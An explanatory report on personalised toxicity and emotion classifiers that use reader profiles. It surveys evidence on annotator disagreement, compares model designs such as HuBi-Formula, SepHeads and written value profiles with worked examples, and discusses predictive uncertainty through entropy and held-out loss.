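# Personalised content-moderation models that use user profiles: predictive gains, risks and safeguards

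## What a personalised moderation model is, and the argument for it

A personalised content-moderation model predicts how a particular person would judge a piece of text, such as whether they would call it toxic, hateful or threatening. It uses the text and a user profile, which is information about that person. The profile can range from an identification number to a record of everything the person has rated. Most moderation software uses only the text, so it gives the same answer for every reader. Interest in personalised models grew because researchers repeatedly found that people often disagree about the same comment.

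### How the classifiers work

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Toxicity classifiers label comments as toxic or harmless, or give each comment a score between the two. Emotion classifiers do the same with labels such as anger, fear and joy. To build either kind, developers collect texts, have people rate them, and adjust a statistical model until its output fits the ratings. The raters, called annotators, are often paid crowd workers and don't have to be users of the platform where the classifier will run. Researchers treat them as stand-ins for users, and most of the evidence about personalised models comes from them.

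Each text normally gets several ratings, which the developer usually turns into a label by majority vote. If three out of five annotators call a comment toxic, the label is "toxic" and the other two ratings have no effect on it. Some datasets keep more information about the ratings. In the Civil Comments data, which Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus* reproduces, the label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, which shows how much they disagreed but not who disagreed. Majority voting is still frequent in toxicity datasets, according to *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026), and it suppresses the opinions of minority groups.

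A general model is a classifier that receives only the text. The best-known example is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. It scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and became the standard tool for toxicity research. They object that Jigsaw's definition treats a reaction that varies between readers as a property of the text. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

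### How researchers score a classifier

Toxic comments are usually a minority, so plain accuracy is misleading. Suppose a reader has rated 100 comments, 20 as toxic and 80 as harmless. A model marks 15 as toxic, and the reader agrees on 10 of them.

| Class | Reader's count | Model's count | Agreed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0.57 |
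| Harmless | 80 | 85 | 75 | 75/80 = 0.94 | 75/85 = 0.88 | 0.91 |

Recall is the share of a class that the model found, so a recall of 0.50 for the toxic class means that it missed half of what this reader considers toxic. Precision is the share of the comments the model assigned to a class that belong there. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here (0.57 + 0.91) / 2 = 0.74. A model that marked every comment harmless would be right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44 because its F1 for the toxic class would be zero.

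### Three practices under one name

A personalised moderation model predicts how a particular reader will react to content. The filtering system in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), for example, keeps a separate threshold for each user on each of ten dimensions, including insult, violence and dehumanisation, and learns the thresholds from what the user flags. A person who is sensitive to violence but tolerates harsh political language gets a lower threshold for violence than for such language. The system also gives each profile a confidence value based on how many items the user has rated. Other designs need very little information. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, report effective personalisation from a single example or definition that the user supplies to a large language model.

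Some systems instead use a profile of the poster and judge a comment partly by who wrote it. That is a different task with different risks, so in this report "user profile" means the reader's profile unless stated otherwise. Filters that users set by hand also differ from personalised models. Jigsaw lists an experimental browser extension that lets people choose how much toxicity they want to see, but a comment's toxicity score is the same for everyone and only the cut-off changes.

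### How much people disagree

The historical starting point is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 17,280 people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five people rated each one. The five raters disagreed on 85% of the comments. Even among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", they were unanimous only 28% of the time.

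These figures overstate disagreement in ordinary online talk, because the researchers deliberately picked contested material. A pilot had shown that people agree most where Perspective's score is very low or very high, so half of the final sample came from the range between 0.5 and 0.8. The comparisons between people are less exposed to this problem. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each characteristic changes the odds that a person rates a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other characteristics constant:

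| Participant | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

Odds are the probability of flagging a comment divided by the probability of not flagging it. If one person flags 29 comments in 100, about the average in these data, odds 1.64 times as high correspond to about 40 in 100. The difference is noticeable, but the groups still overlap a great deal. Men and women did not differ significantly.

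A reanalysis of the same data complicates that last result. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) examined a separate survey question, which asked whether participants wanted a comment removed from the site. On comments where raters were split about removal, women wanted it more often than men (a predicted 33% against 30%), although they rated the comments no more toxic. Asian participants also wanted removal more often than white participants, without rating the comments more toxic. Agreement on removal was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the toxicity ratings, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.27.

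Independent samples show similar disagreement. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 study in which 2,622 people in Germany and the United States judged invented social media posts. About 60% found "Women should be punched in the face" very or extremely hateful, and at most 52% wanted it deleted. Disagreement narrowed for the more extreme "Women should be killed", which 83% of the American sample and 87% of the German sample found very or extremely hateful. The type and severity of the message shaped these judgements, while the sender's identity made almost no difference.

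Members of a targeted group are not always more sensitive than outsiders. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), a newer dataset, outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. This need not conflict with the survey, in which LGBTQ+ participants flagged more comments overall, because the survey's comments could be about any topic. But it means that the same profile can go with higher toxicity ratings for some texts and lower ratings for others.

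### The argument for personalisation

The case for moving from a general to a personalised model rests on four premises:

1. Disagreement about toxicity is often legitimate.
2. Any single label overrules some readers.
3. A profile predicts how a reader departs from the majority.
4. Matching a reader's own rating serves that reader.

Premise 1 is a moral claim that depends partly on facts about why people disagree. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) defends it by separating two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose ratings lie far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from an affected community may understand a comment better than the majority does.

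An obvious objection to this argument is that people disagree because nobody has told them what "toxic" or "hateful" means. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. Annotators asked for their personal view agreed 74% of the time on average, and those given a short definition of hate speech did no better. Those given detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time. This is strong evidence that people can apply a common rule, but weaker evidence that they share a common view, because the guidelines required them to set their own views aside.

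Some disagreement, however, is plainly not worth preserving. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews research on four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Partisanship is another source of such disagreement, and *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) examines flagging in disputes over party politics, vaccination, climate change and abortion. The premise can therefore be little more than that disagreement is often legitimate.

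Premise 2 follows almost from logic alone, because if readers differ, a single label must contradict some of them. Which readers it contradicts is an empirical question. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators, let one randomly chosen member decide on each comment that the team had rated, and measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group this removed. Even with a team that mirrored the US population, Black and LGB (lesbian, gay and bisexual) users got the least protection. The method may explain part of this result. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the moderator who decided was often one of the few people whose rating represented their own group, which tied decisions to that group's perceptions almost automatically.

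The moral objection to premise 2 is that a platform needs one policy that it applies consistently, and that any policy overrules some readers. Röttger and colleagues make the practical part of this argument when they recommend labels that encode a single rule for content moderation. The objection is strongest for deletion, which affects everyone, and much weaker for hiding, blurring or ranking a comment in one person's feed.

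Premise 3 is empirical. Chen and Lee trained a model on the comment, the rater's demographics and a learned numerical code for each rater, to fill in judgements missing from the survey. Given one judgement to remove and one to keep, the model ranked the two correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% for a model given only the text. Kumar and colleagues had earlier reported that tuning Perspective's threshold to each person raised accuracy by 86% on average.

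However, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found many comments in the Kumar data where grouping the annotators by any trait, known or unknown, could not explain the split in their ratings. They suspect that five annotators per comment are too few, since the problem disappeared in two datasets with 70 or more per comment. They also found that gender and race explain part of the polarisation. The result is mainly a reason for caution about profiles that consist of group membership. Xu and Jurgens likewise warn that what is true of a group on average may not be true of a given member. The result applies less to profiles built from a person's own past ratings.

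Premise 4 mixes a factual claim about what benefits people with a moral claim about their right to set their own standards. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) makes the general case for personalising language models, but not for personalising moderation. Gârbacea argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist, but concedes that personalisation risks filter bubbles, manipulation and "value lock-in", in which a system holds people to the values they started with.

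Some evidence suggests that readers' own perception of toxicity matters for their behaviour. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes six online discussion groups in which members' ratings of their group's toxicity correlated only weakly (r = 0.15) with Perspective's score for it. Members' personal sensitivity to toxicity still predicted participation after the researchers adjusted for that score. The measured score had little room to vary across only six groups, so the low correlation is weak evidence.

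The problem with premise 4 is that rating a comment as toxic is not the same as wanting it hidden. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, but it is hard to tell whether that was a benefit or a loss without asking them. Kumar and colleagues asked their participants what they wanted to see. Of the comments that participants rated at least slightly toxic, only 37% were ones they did not want to see, so a filter that hid everything its user called toxic would mostly hide comments the user was willing to read. When participants did not want to see a comment themselves, 70% of the time they wanted it removed for everyone, which a personal filter cannot do.

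## How a user profile enters the classifier

A general toxicity classifier usually has two parts. A text encoder, typically a pretrained language model such as BERT, turns the comment into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Comments with similar meanings get similar vectors. An output layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Modeling Uncertainty in Personalized Emotion Prediction with Normalizing Flows* (Miłkowski, Karanowski and colleagues, 2023) describes the personalised version as the same model with a third part, a "profile extractor" that turns information about the reader into a second vector. The output layer uses both vectors.

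Designs differ mainly in what goes into that second vector. Some newer designs omit it and describe the reader to a language model in ordinary words.

### Two readers and one comment

Tara and Sofia, two invented users, are both 34, have university degrees and live in the same city. They read the comment "Only an idiot would believe this." A general model gives it an insult score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the platform treats anything above 0.5 as insulting. The comment therefore passes for both of them, although Sofia minds such remarks and Tara doesn't.

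Both women have already rated three other comments from 0 (not insulting) to 4 (very insulting), and so have six other people:

| Earlier comment | Average of all eight ratings | Standard deviation | Tara | Sofia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You clearly can't read" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "What a silly thing to say" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| A jibe about someone's weight | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from the average. Tara tolerates remarks about people's intelligence but dislikes remarks about their bodies, and only some designs can store that distinction.

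### Demographic attributes

The least individual profile is a set of facts that many people share. *Personal Bias in Prediction of Emotions Elicited by Textual Opinions* (Miłkowski, Gruza and colleagues, 2021) added such facts to the text vector as extra numbers. Its 8,853 Polish respondents had supplied their sex, age, education, income, political beliefs and other details. With a language model, the developer can write the facts into the prompt instead. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) did this with 5 to 20 attributes per person, depending on the dataset.

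Kazienko and Kocoń (2022) state in *Personalized NLP* that this approach assumes some social groups perceive content in the same way. Tara and Sofia have the same age, sex, education and home town, so the model stores the same profile for both and must make the same prediction. Adding more attributes would eventually give them different profiles, but that helps only if the attribute on which they differ has something to do with insults.

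### A user identifier

A model can also receive only the user's identity, usually as a one-hot vector, a list with one position for every user that has a 1 at this user's position and zeros everywhere else. If Tara is the second of five users, her vector is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The model learns her taste from her ratings during training, when it fits a weight to her position, because the vector itself contains no information about her taste.

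If the vector goes straight into the output layer, that weight is a fixed amount added to every insult score for that user. Suppose the model learns −0.2 for Tara and +0.2 for Sofia. The new comment's score of 0.5 then becomes 0.3 for Tara, who sees it as harmless, and 0.7 for Sofia, who sees it as insulting. Both predictions are right, but a new jibe about someone's body weight that also scored 0.5 would wrongly drop to 0.3 for Tara.

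In *StudEmo*, Ngo, Candri and colleagues (2022) point out that a one-hot vector grows with the number of users. For Measuring Hate Speech, a public dataset with 7,912 annotators, it would be about ten times as long as the 768 numbers that the standard version of BERT uses to represent a text. They replaced it with a special token, a made-up word that stands for one user. In *What if Ground Truth is Subjective?*, Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues (2022) put this token in front of the comment and retrained the language model with it. Because the encoder processes the token together with the words, it can learn that "idiot" bothers Sofia more than Tara without changing how it treats remarks about weight. This method takes more computation because the encoder has to process every text again in each round of training, whereas models that leave the encoder unchanged can compute the text vectors once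 and reuse them.

### HuBi-Formula and HuBi-Medium

Kocoń, Gruza and colleagues (2021), in *Learning personal human biases and representations for subjective tasks*, proposed a family of models based on "human bias", meaning a person's tendency to rate higher or lower than other people do. HuBi-Formula calculates this tendency directly from past ratings. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues, in *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

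HB(u, d) = (1/n) × Σ (v − μ) / σ

Here u is the user, d is a category such as insult, and n is the number of texts the user has rated. For each of those texts, v is the user's rating, μ is the average rating and σ is the standard deviation. The sum runs over all n texts. Dividing by σ gives a deviation more weight when the other raters largely agreed.

Tara rated the first comment one point below average, and the standard deviation was 1, so her deviation is −1. She also rated the second comment one point below average, but its standard deviation was only 0.5, so her deviation is −2. Her rating of the third matched the average, so her deviation is 0. Her bias is (−1 − 2 + 0) / 3 = −1. Sofia's is (1 + 2 + 0) / 3 = +1.

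HuBi-Formula attaches this number to the text vector, along with the user's biases for any other categories, and the output layer learns how much weight to give it. If the weight is 0.2, the new comment scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for Tara and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for Sofia. These predictions match those from the one-hot vector and have the same weakness, because the average of Tara's deviations doesn't show that she judged the jibe about someone's weight as harshly as everyone else did.

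The HuBi-Simple variant learns the bias during training instead of calculating it. In emotion data, Kazienko and Kocoń found correlations of at least 90% between the learned and calculated biases, so the formula seems to capture most of the information a single number per category can hold.

HuBi-Medium replaces the single number with a learned user vector. It borrows the idea from recommender systems, which learn one vector for each customer and match it against a vector for each product. The procedure, with the settings that Kanclerz and colleagues used, is:

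1. Give each user a vector of 50 random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01.
2. Bring the user vector and the text vector to the same length.
3. Multiply the two position by position.
4. Pass the products through the output layer to get a prediction.
5. Compare the prediction with the user's real rating, adjust the user vector and the model's weights to reduce the error, and repeat with the next rating.

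Ngo and colleagues write their version as a single equation:

y = W₃ (a(W₁x) ⊗ a(W₂z)) + Σ b

Here x is the text vector and z is the user vector. W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of learned weights, a is a simple non-linear function, and ⊗ is position-by-position multiplication. The last term adds a learned number b for each word in the text, and each word's number is the same for all users.

Multiplying the user's vector by the comment's vector lets the user's influence depend on the text. In a simplified example, each vector has two positions, the first for remarks about intelligence and the second for remarks about bodies. The new comment is (0.5, 0). If Tara's vector is (0.6, 1.4) and Sofia's is (1.4, 1.4), the products add up to 0.3 for Tara and 0.7 for Sofia, as before. A jibe about weight, with the vector (0, 0.5), scores 0.7 for both of them. In a real model the positions don't have such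 clear meanings, so Tara's profile would be 50 numbers that nobody can interpret.

### SepHeads: one output layer for each annotator

Another way to separate Tara from Sofia is to give each of them her own output layer, or head, while all annotators share a text encoder. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built such a model in *Dealing with Disagreements*, and Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) later named the design SepHeads, for "separate heads", in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*. During training, each rating adjusts only the shared encoder and the head of the person who gave it.

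Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues originally used the heads' votes to predict the majority label, and the disagreement between heads to measure uncertainty. *Personalization up to a Point* (Moscato, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead personalises the predictions by using the output of one annotator's head as the prediction for that person. In the example, Tara's head could learn to give little weight to the parts of the text vector associated with remarks about intelligence and much more to those associated with remarks about bodies. It would then score the new comment at about 0.3, while Sofia's head would score it at about 0.7.

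Training a separate head for each annotator takes a lot of data. With BERT's 768 numbers, a head that chooses between "toxic" and "harmless" has 2 × 768 weights and two constants, or 1,538 values to learn, which three ratings can't determine. One of the datasets that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used was well suited to this design because its 18 annotators had rated about 4,800 posts each on average. In Measuring Hate Speech, the average is 17 ratings per person. *Capturing perspectives of crowdsourced annotators in subjective learning tasks* names the need for so much data per annotator as the main weakness of models that predict each annotator separately, and proposes learned annotator vectors instead.

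Heinisch and colleagues place SepHeads about halfway between a single model for everyone and a separate model for each person. They also tested recommender-style designs similar to HuBi-Medium, in which people with similar rating patterns can end up with similar vectors, so one person's ratings can help fill gaps in another's. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses less computation by grouping annotators who tend to agree, so that the number of models depends on the number of groups. Tara would then get her group's predictions, even where she disagrees with the group.

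### Past ratings in a prompt

A language model can also receive the rating history itself. Sorensen and colleagues give the model a prompt containing texts the person has rated, their ratings, and then the new text. The model returns a probability for each possible answer. They trained it on other people's ratings, so it learned how to generalise from someone's examples, but its weights contain nothing about Tara or Sofia. Ngo and colleagues had earlier tried a form of this idea without prompts. They converted four texts that a user had rated into vectors and attached these, with the ratings, to the vector of the new text.

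The system stores three comments with Tara's ratings of 1, 0 and 3, and the same comments with Sofia's ratings of 3, 2 and 3. The model might give a probability of 0.3 that Tara would call the new comment insulting and 0.7 that Sofia would. It could also infer that Tara dislikes remarks about bodies, because the system keeps the individual comments rather than an average. But the jibe about weight was also the harshest of the three comments, so Tara's ratings could instead mean that she objects only to severe insults. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a mild joke about someone's weight, and the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine which is right.

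### A written value profile

A value profile is a short written description of the values that would explain a user's past ratings. Sorensen and colleagues use two language models to produce and apply it. The first writes the profile from the user's rating history. The second sees only the profile and the new text, and predicts the user's rating. The researchers trained only the second model, partly because training the first to improve the predictions might lead it to write profiles that people can't understand.

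Sofia's profile might read "Considers any personal remark insulting, even a mild one." Tara's might read "Accepts mild insults as part of debate but objects to severe ones", which fits her ratings but misses the real reason for them. The prediction for the new comment could still be correct for both. Unlike the other designs, this one lets Tara see the mistake and replace "severe ones" with "remarks about people's bodies".

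The user can also write the profile from the start. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes DIY-MOD, a system in which people explain in their own words what they are sensitive to, or upload an example image. If the description is vague, the system asks a follow-up question, such as whether a filter for political content should cover all political topics or only discussions of civilian casualties. The user also states how distressing the content is. People can export a finished filter for others to use, for instance in an eating disorder support group. DIY-MOD uses the description to decide how to alter a post for that user, so it doesn't need to predict a toxicity rating. This avoids the problem that people are often willing to read comments they consider toxic.

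### Thresholds for each category

The last design stores a user's threshold for each category and compares it with a comment's severity score. If Tara's threshold for insults is 0.7 and Sofia's is 0.3, a comment that scores 0.5 stays visible to Tara but is hidden from Sofia. With a single category, this is equivalent to HuBi-Formula, because adding 0.2 to Sofia's score has the same effect as lowering her threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. Like HuBi-Formula, a threshold changes how many insults a user sees but not how those insults rank by severity.

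PRISM, the system in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, adds several steps to this comparison. One model first translates the user's thresholds into words. A value between 0.55 and 0.75 becomes "tolerant", for example, and one below 0.15 becomes "extremely sensitive". Language models with assigned roles, such as linguist or psychologist, then receive this description and rate the severity of the comment. The profile can therefore affect both the score and the threshold it is compared with. If Sofia is described as sensitive, the models may give the comment 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the system then compares that higher score with her low threshold.

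PRISM also gives each category a weight, which is meant to show how much the user cares about it. The weight is the standard deviation of the severity scores of everything the user has been shown, so it measures how much the content varied and doesn't depend on the user's own decisions. If Tara and Sofia had read the same comments and the models had given those comments the same scores for both users, they would have the same weights.

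A new user starts with the population's median thresholds. The profile's confidence value is the number of rated items divided by 100, capped at 1, so three ratings would give Tara a confidence of 0.03. The annotators in the experiments had each rated 10 to 25 comments, so their confidence by this formula would be at most 0.25. The experiments therefore didn't test the system at the point where it is meant to rely fully on what it has learned about a user.

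### New users and readable profiles

| Design | Data needed about the user | Can it serve an unseen user? | Can the user read or edit the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | Answers to a questionnaire | Yes | Yes, but only to correct facts |
| User identifier | Ratings to train on | Only after more training | No |
| HuBi-Formula | Ratings of texts that others have also rated | Yes, after a few ratings | Yes, as one number per category |
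| HuBi-Medium | Ratings to train on | Only after more training | No |
| SepHeads | Many ratings to train on | Only after training a new head | No |
| Past ratings in a prompt | A few rated texts | Yes, after a few ratings | Yes, by correcting or deleting ratings |
| Written value profile | Rated texts or the user's own description | Yes | Yes, directly |
| Thresholds for each category | Items the user has flagged or left alone | Yes, starting from the median | Yes, if the platform shows them |

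Whether a design can serve an unseen user depends mostly on where it stores the profile. Identifiers, HuBi-Medium and SepHeads store user information in parameters that only training can set. For a new user, HuBi-Medium has only a random starting vector, and SepHeads has no head at all. A developer could train just the new part, but would have to do so for every person who joins. The other designs take the profile as an input, so adding a user requires that person's data but no retraining.

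HuBi-Formula can calculate a user's bias only from texts that other people have also rated. Miłkowski and colleagues (2021) explain that this works for anyone who has rated texts from an earlier collection, because the averages and standard deviations for those texts are already known. On a live platform, most comments have no ratings from other people. The platform would first have to ask new users to rate a fixed set of texts, which is how Ngo and colleagues imagine such a system starting up. Past ratings in a prompt don't have this restriction, since Tara's ratings are useful even if nobody else has seen the same comments.

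The published tests reflect these differences. Sorensen and colleagues trained on one half of the raters and tested on the other half, so the model had not seen any of the test raters before. Ngo and colleagues tested only on raters whose earlier ratings were in the training data, and Moscato and colleagues had to do the same because they used SepHeads. Success on raters the model has learned from doesn't show that it would work for someone who has just signed up.

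Being able to edit a profile is also less useful if the effect of an edit is unclear. When Tara deletes a rating from her history, she can't easily predict how the language model will use the remaining ones. A written profile is easier to change sensibly, and Sorensen and colleagues found that their model's predictions shifted in line with the meaning of the description. But Tara still has to trust the model to apply her sentence as she meant it. A plain threshold is the only profile that would let her work out the result herself, provided the platform shows her the severity score and calculates it without using her profile.

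## Predictive uncertainty, and whether a profile reduces it

Predictive uncertainty is how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible ratings. If half of all readers find "Only an idiot would believe this" insulting, a good general model gives every reader a 50% chance of finding it insulting, which is the most uncertain prediction possible with two answers. A profile might change the probability to 90% for Sofia and 10% for Tara. The model is now much less uncertain about both readers, but this is an improvement only if readers with their profiles find such comments insulting at about those rates.

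### Where the uncertainty comes from

A model can be uncertain about a rating because people differ from one another, because the same person would answer differently on another day, or because the model hasn't learned enough from its training data. Miłkowski and colleagues list the same three causes. A profile can help only with the differences between people. It can't make anyone's ratings more consistent, and it gives the model more to learn.

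People disagree a great deal even when they work from the same instructions. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) examined 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators had classed as cyberbullying. The annotators had a written rubric with examples, yet all five chose the same severity level (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1% of the comments.

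Some of this variation reflects where people draw the line. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. The annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decision, and in 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. These pairs judged much the same words differently, and a profile could in principle record that difference. Other causes are harder to capture. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists genuine disagreement alongside ambiguous texts and unsure annotators, and either of the last two could lead one person to give two different answers.

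*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) measured how often people give the same text a different label the second time they see it. Native German speakers who were fluent in English labelled 96 short texts as hateful or not hateful, then labelled them again at least two weeks later. Among the 22 who finished both rounds and passed the attention checks, two people gave the same label 64.2% of the time, and a person repeated their own label 74.5% of the time. Half of the texts were repeated in the other language, but translation doesn't explain the inconsistency, because self-agreement was higher for those texts (76.9%) than for texts repeated in the same language (72.3%).

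In this experiment, two people disagreed 35.8% of the time, and one person contradicted their own earlier answer 25.5% of the time. If people had no lasting differences, these two rates would be the same. The gap between them reflects those differences, so even a profile that captured everything stable about a person would leave about 70% of the disagreement.

The same figure also limits how accurate a model can be. If each annotator gave their usual answer to any text 85% of the time, two independent answers to the same text would match 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, as in the experiment, and even a perfect model of that annotator would be wrong 15% of the time. If the inconsistency were instead confined to texts where the annotator is equally likely to give either answer, a perfect model would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

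The experiment was small, and one annotator repeated only 20% of their answers. Random answers would match about half the time, so this person may have swapped the two labels. Without this annotator, the average would be about 77%. However, a related experiment gave similar results. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 annotators repeat four language tasks after two weeks. This paper is the source of the 25% inconsistency figure that Xu and Jurgens report. For offensive language, self-agreement was 74.4% and agreement between people was 68.3%. The gap is narrower here, perhaps because the researchers deliberately chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Users who flag comments during an argument may be more or less consistent than these annotators.

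Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to use self-agreement to separate subjective texts, on which people differ but stick to their views, from ambiguous ones, on which they waver. Two experts classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications bore no significant relation to the agreement figures, and the experts often disagreed with each other. The experiment therefore offers no way to tell how much of the disagreement about a given comment a profile could explain.

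Uncertainty that comes from the model itself needs a different measurement. *Prediction Uncertainty Estimation for Hate Speech Classification* (Miok, Nguyen-Doan and colleagues, 2019) used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times with random parts of the neural network switched off. If the predictions vary widely, the training data weren't enough to determine what the model should predict. If every run gives a probability close to 50%, the model has probably learned that people disagree about the comment, and more data of the same kind won't help. The model in this study used only the text, so in the second case a profile that identified which readers object could still help.

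### Entropy and held-out loss

Entropy is the standard measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum is over the possible ratings, p is the probability of each rating, and the result is in bits. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 prediction has 0.47 bits, and a prediction made with certainty has 0 bits.

Entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, so a model can lower it by becoming more confident. Held-out loss also depends on what people actually answered. Each rating left out of training receives a penalty, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. The penalty is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.32 bits for 0.1. Held-out loss is the average penalty. Many papers use the natural logarithm instead, which gives the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

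Suppose a profile divides the readers of the "idiot" comment into two equally large groups, and the model predicts that 90% of one group and 10% of the other will find it insulting. If those predictions are correct, the model gives the real answer a probability of 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise, so its average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. The profile therefore reduces the loss from the original 1 bit by 0.53 bits.

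Now suppose the profile records something irrelevant, such as whether the reader prefers tea or coffee, and the model makes the same predictions because of a coincidence in its training data. In reality, half the tea drinkers and half the coffee drinkers find the comment insulting. The model is then wrong half the time, and its average loss is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 3.32 = 1.74 bits.

| Prediction | Entropy | Loss if the groups really differ | Loss if they don't |
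|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% for one group, 10% for the other | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.74 bits |

The personalised model has the same low entropy in both cases, so entropy alone can't distinguish a useful profile from a harmful one. Predictions this confident have to be right about 73% of the time to match the loss of a model that assigns everyone a probability of 50%.

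### Why extra information can make a trained model worse

For an ideal predictor, one that uses the true share of readers who would give each rating, a profile can't do harm. Its prediction for all readers is the average of its predictions for the separate groups. Averaging different probabilities moves them towards the middle, where entropy is higher. The separate predictions must therefore have lower entropy on average, or the same entropy if the profile is irrelevant. In symbols:

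H(Y | X, P) ≤ H(Y | X)

Here Y is the rating, X is the text and P is the profile. The left side is the average entropy when the predictor has the text and the profile, and the right side is the average when it has only the text.

The rule holds on average but not for every reader. If 90% of readers call a comment toxic, a general prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Suppose profiles divide these readers into two groups, with 80% who all call the comment toxic and 20% who are evenly split. Entropy falls to zero for the larger group and rises to 1 bit for the smaller one, which gives an average of 0.2 bits. The higher uncertainty for the smaller group is correct, so a developer who counted every rise in entropy as a failure would penalise the model for accurate predictions.

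A trained model has to estimate the true shares from a limited number of ratings, and each extra piece of information about users gives it another chance to fit a coincidence. An experiment by Sorensen and colleagues shows that this is a practical concern. They trained a language model to predict 160 people's toxicity ratings, with and without written value profiles. The loss was 0.668 nats without a profile. It fell to 0.594 with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, but rose to 0.706 with profiles that a smaller model wrote from the same rating histories. The 95% confidence intervals for 0.668 and 0.706 just touch, so part of the increase may be due to chance.

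Sorensen and colleagues also suggest dividing the total uncertainty into a part that a profile removes and a remainder, which they call aleatoric, meaning irreducible. In the toxicity data, the most informative profile, up to 16 of a person's own past ratings, removed 0.105 of the 0.668 nats of uncertainty, or 16%. Calling the other 84% irreducible is too strong, because it includes both people's inconsistency and whatever the profile left out or the model failed to learn, which a better profile or model could reduce.

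### The first direct test

Miłkowski and colleagues were the first to test directly whether profiles reduce the uncertainty of toxicity and emotion models. Earlier personalised models had mostly produced a single answer, but their models produced a probability density, a curve that is higher where a rating is more likely.

They built the curve with a conditional normalizing flow. The flow starts from a simple bell curve and passes it through a series of reversible functions that stretch some regions and squeeze others. The result can have several peaks, for instance when a reader will probably feel either no anger or a great deal. The flow is conditional because the text vector and the user vector control the stretching, so every combination of text and reader gets its own curve. Its height at a rating y is:

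p(y | text, user) = p₀(f(y)) × |det ∂f/∂y|

The function f maps the rating back to a point on the original bell curve, and p₀ is the curve's height at that point. The last factor corrects for the stretching, so that the total probability stays at 1. When the model predicts several ratings at once, y is a list of them.

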